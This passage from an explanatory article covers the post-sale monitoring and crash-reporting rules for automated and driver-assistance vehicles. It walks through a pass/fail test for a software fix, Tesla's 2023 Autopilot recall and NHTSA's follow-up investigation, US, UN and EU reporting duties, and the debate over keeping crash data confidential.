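The manufacturer then releases the correction in stages, first to 1,000 cars and then to 10,000. Before the second stage, the engineers should write down what result would show that it worked. In a week, 10,000 cars would brake for shadows about 15 times in total at the faulty rate, but only once or twice at the old rate. The engineers might decide that the correction passes if there are five or fewer cases that week.

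| What the correction does | Expected cases in the week | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 15.4 | 0.2% |
| **Removes half of the extra brakings** | 8.4 | 16% |
| **Restores the old rate** | 1.4 | 99.7% |

The test also needs a minimum number of drives under bridges in low sun, because even an ineffective correction would pass in a cloudy week. The engineers should choose the limit before they see the results, because afterwards they would be tempted to accept seven cases as close enough.

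### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Tesla's 2023 Autopilot recall shows how long a dispute can last when nobody has agreed on such a test. Autopilot is a Level 2 system whose Autosteer feature keeps the car in its lane. In August 2021 NHTSA began investigating crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot had hit stationary emergency vehicles. On 12 December 2023 Tesla filed recall 23V-838, which covered about 2 million cars, nearly all the Teslas on US roads.

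The recall report described the defect as controls that might not be enough to prevent drivers from misusing Autosteer. Tesla did not agree with NHTSA's analysis but agreed to the recall. Its over-the-air update made the warnings more prominent, added checks when drivers switched Autosteer on, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

In April 2024, NHTSA published its findings on 956 crashes. It had set aside 489 of them, for example because Autopilot was off or the data were insufficient. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Fourteen people died in those 211 crashes. In another 145, the car left a slippery road, and in 111 it left the road after the driver had accidentally switched Autosteer off.

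Tesla had logs and often video from crashed cars, the distance its fleet had driven with Autopilot on, and, in newer cars, a camera facing the driver. But NHTSA found that a car could report a crash only if it had a mobile signal and its antenna survived, and that Tesla mostly received data on crashes that set off airbags or similar restraints. Airbags inflate in only 18% of the crashes reported to US police, so any crash rate Tesla calculated from this data left out an unknown number of crashes.

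Tesla also seems to have learned little about the defect from its customers. The recall report lists nine warranty claims in two years that might be related. The low number is unsurprising, since trusting a car too much doesn't lead drivers to have it repaired. NHTSA described a gap between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do, and such a gap is easier to find with a questionnaire than with a sensor. The insurance institute's survey, published 14 months before the recall, found this gap among many Autopilot users.

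NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 and immediately opened another, RQ24-009, into whether the remedy was adequate. It soon listed 20 crashes of cars that had the new software. In tests with the cabin camera covered, the agency found no difference between the old and new software in when warnings began. Owners also had to switch on part of the remedy themselves and could easily switch it off again.

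The 20 crashes are weak evidence that the remedy failed, because even a good remedy would not prevent every crash among 2 million cars. To judge the remedy by crashes, investigators would need the crash rate per mile with Autopilot on, before and after the update. They could not compare updated cars with similar cars still waiting for the update, because Tesla sent it to almost the whole fleet within weeks. The covered camera is better evidence, because it shows a specific way an inattentive driver could get around the new controls.

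Because the defect concerned inattention, Tesla could have tested the remedy more directly by using the cabin cameras to compare how long drivers looked away from the road before and after the update. The recall report set no target for this measure. NHTSA's investigation, RQ24-009, was still open in late 2025, a year and a half after it began.

### Reporting in the United States

A manufacturer that decides its cars have a safety defect must notify NHTSA within five working days, even if it has already repaired them over the air. Because this duty depends on the company's own decision, NHTSA also collects crash reports under its Standing General Order, issued in 2021 and last amended in 2025. The order covers crashes on public roads in which the driving system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. The table is based on NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission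 to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026).

| What happened | Level 2 | Automated driving system |
|---|---|---|
| **Death, hospital treatment, airbag inflation, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck** | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| **A vehicle towed away** | No report | Report within five days |
| **Only property damage** | No report | Monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved |
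| **Near miss** | No report | No report |

The five days begin when the company has "notice" of the crash, whether or not it has verified the account. Notice can come from telemetry, a news story, a lawsuit or a customer's phone call. A driver telling customer service that Autopilot was on when the airbags inflated is therefore enough, even if the car sent no data. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla because many of its reports came several months after the crashes. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

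A car can also count as involved in a crash without touching anything. If it brakes for no reason and the two cars behind it collide, the company must report the crash when it is severe enough. In the hypothetical fleet, the faulty update causes nearly 11,000 unneeded brakings and about two collisions a year. But if it is a Level 2 fleet and nobody goes to hospital, no airbag inflates and no pedestrian or cyclist is hit, NHTSA receives no crash reports.

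NHTSA considered this trade-off when it renewed the order in 2026. It declined to add near misses because of the burden on companies, and said reports of minor collisions were less likely to lead to useful action. The burden is already considerable. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) estimates 3,704 reports a year on Level 2 crashes, which the agency considers a high estimate, and 5,425 reportable crashes a year of automated systems, or about 175 a week in total. The agency plans to make the order a permanent regulation.

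Reporting a near miss would probably take less than the two hours that NHTSA allows for a crash, because there would be no injuries or damage to describe. But the hypothetical fleet alone would have 30 near misses a day, so yearly counts with the distance driven would be far more practical than separate reports.

California requires more of driverless car companies, including a report on each police notice of a traffic violation. In 2025 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles also proposed replacing yearly intervention counts with reports on system failures, stranded vehicles and hard braking, which would give the public an early indicator of safety problems. These requirements don't apply to Level 2 systems such as Tesla's FSD.

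### UN and European rules

Many countries outside the United States use UN vehicle regulations, under which an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. UN Regulation 171, in force since 2024, covers driver assistance systems that both steer and control speed. Manufacturers must notify the approval authority of safety-critical occurrences. Each year they must also report the number of events, the distance driven with the system and how often the system deactivated itself. Because these reports include distance, they can be used to calculate rates, unlike reports under the US order.

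In September 2026, the UN working party on automated vehicles amended the continued compliance requirements in Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The amendments align them with the rules for automated lane keeping.

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum approved two parallel texts on automated driving, but neither yet binds manufacturers everywhere. Global Technical Regulation 26 is a model for countries such as the United States, Canada and China, which must turn it into national law before it binds manufacturers there. According to GlobalAutoRegs, twelve parties voted for it, including these countries and the EU, and three abstained. NHTSA (2026) had asked for public comments on the draft to inform the US position and possible domestic action.

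UN Regulation 185 will apply directly in countries that approve vehicles before sale. According to the United Nations, it counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties object within six months of the notification of 30 July 2026, which means by 30 January 2027. It would enter into force on adoption, but a country that objects would not have to apply it.

Both texts require manufacturers to keep monitoring their vehicles after sale. According to Mondaq, manufacturers must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required, and submit safety data every year. Reportable events include collisions, emergency manoeuvres, driving outside the operating conditions, cybersecurity incidents and unauthorised modifications. This list is much broader than the US order's, because several of these events can happen without a crash.

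Whether unneeded braking is reportable may depend on the guidance that accompanies the rules. GlobalAutoRegs reports that one proposal would count systematic or repeated deviations from the driving requirements as a failure to comply, and that some deviations that reveal an unreasonable risk would count after a single report. The extra braking under bridges would probably count as a failure to comply. A May 2026 draft also contained reporting templates and thresholds for critical events, according to GlobalAutoRegs, but guidance can't create new obligations. The working party submitted a version dated 13 November 2026 to the forum.

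In the EU, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already covers fully automated vehicles that operate in a predefined area, on a fixed route between hubs or in a car park. The original version requires manufacturers to report, within a month, any occurrence that they have to remedy, and to submit a general report every year. The Commission has since amended the regulation, and the latest consolidated version is from March 2026.

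The EU's AI Act has a chapter on monitoring AI systems after sale and reporting serious incidents, but that chapter doesn't apply directly to vehicles covered by EU approval law. As Fernández Llorca and colleagues explain, the act affects vehicles through the rules for their own sector. When the Commission writes new vehicle rules on AI safety components, it must take account of the act's requirements on matters such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. It doesn't have to consider the duty to monitor after sale, which is in a different chapter. In practice, a carmaker's monitoring duties come from vehicle law.

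| Rule | Systems | Prompt reports | Regular reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| **US General Order** | Level 2 and automated driving | Severe crashes, within five days | Lesser crashes of automated systems, monthly |
| **UN Regulation 171** | Driver assistance | Safety-critical occurrences | Yearly counts, distance driven and deactivations by the system |
| **EU 2022/1426, original text** | Fully automated vehicles in three uses | Occurrences that need a remedy, within a month | Yearly |
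| **UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26** | Automated driving, Levels 3 to 5 | Critical events, with follow-up within 30 days where required | Yearly safety data |

### What the reports leave out

None of the duties in the table requires a manufacturer to ask drivers what they think the system can do, or to pass on what they say about events short of a crash. The US order treats a customer's account only as notice of a crash. The EU regulation's definition of monitoring includes "data from other sources", which could cover complaints, but it defines reporting as the data a manufacturer submits to show how safely the system performs. A company can therefore collect many accounts of cars creeping towards pedestrians and leave them out of its reports if nobody was hit.

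An older US rule requires larger carmakers to send NHTSA the number of consumer complaints every quarter, sorted by component, with categories such as forward collision avoidance and lane departure prevention. These totals could show a sudden rise in complaints, but not what drivers said, and the categories predate systems that drive through a city. NHTSA also treats the totals as confidential.

The UN rules could fill some of this gap without requiring companies to send in every comment. A yearly report could include the number of safety complaints, the share that the company matched to a recording, and the share of those matched complaints that the recording contradicted. For Level 2 systems, it could also include the results of a short test of what drivers know about the system, such as whether it stops at red lights. Even an imprecise survey would reveal a problem if a third of drivers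 believed that a supervised system needed no supervision. Manufacturers would object that surveys are unreliable, and they would be right about small differences.

The next phase of the UN rules seems more likely to add driving measures. In October 2026 the European Commission presented tests of such measures on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near crashes from human driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. A score of 0.883 means the measure ranks a random crash as more dangerous than a random stretch of normal driving 88% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Because crashes are so rare, most alarms from either measure would still be false. NHTSA is also revising its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on data reporting and on monitoring after deployment, and is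 taking comments until July 2027.

### Confidentiality and publication

Companies that report crashes to NHTSA can ask it to withhold details such as the software version and the written account of the crash. In 2025 Tesla opposed a Washington Post lawsuit seeking this information, arguing that competitors could use it to judge how well each version of its hardware and software worked.

Manufacturers also have better arguments against publication than competition. Crash counts without mileage make the company with the most cars look the most dangerous. A recording may show an injured stranger, and a time and place can identify a driver even without a name. Regulators should worry most that publication can discourage a company from looking for problems. If every near miss that a company finds makes the news, the easiest way to improve its reputation is to install fewer of the triggers that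 detect them.

Aviation reduces this risk through a reporting system that NASA has run since 1976. Pilots and others report safety problems, and NASA removes identifying details before publishing their accounts. A pilot who admits a mistake risks a career, but a company may hide a defect to protect its sales, so the system is an imperfect model for carmakers.

The case for publication is that outsiders find problems that companies miss or don't mention, as Austin's school district did with its bus cameras. Researchers also need published mileage to compare crash rates. Pedestrians, who share the risk, can't know whether a company has corrected a fault unless somebody publishes the evidence.

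Software versions are especially poor candidates for secrecy because anyone checking whether an update worked needs to know which cars had it, as the dispute in Austin showed. Competitors would learn something from crash rates by version, but not how to build the software. Regulators could require companies to publish counts, distances and software versions every quarter, along with the test each correction had to pass and its result. The videos, exact locations and source code could stay with the company and the regulator.

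According to GlobalAutoRegs, the guidance for the new UN rules covers the confidentiality and publication of information, and the drafting group closed its discussion of the topic in the spring. Guidance can't add obligations, so any duty to publish would have to come from national law or a later amendment.
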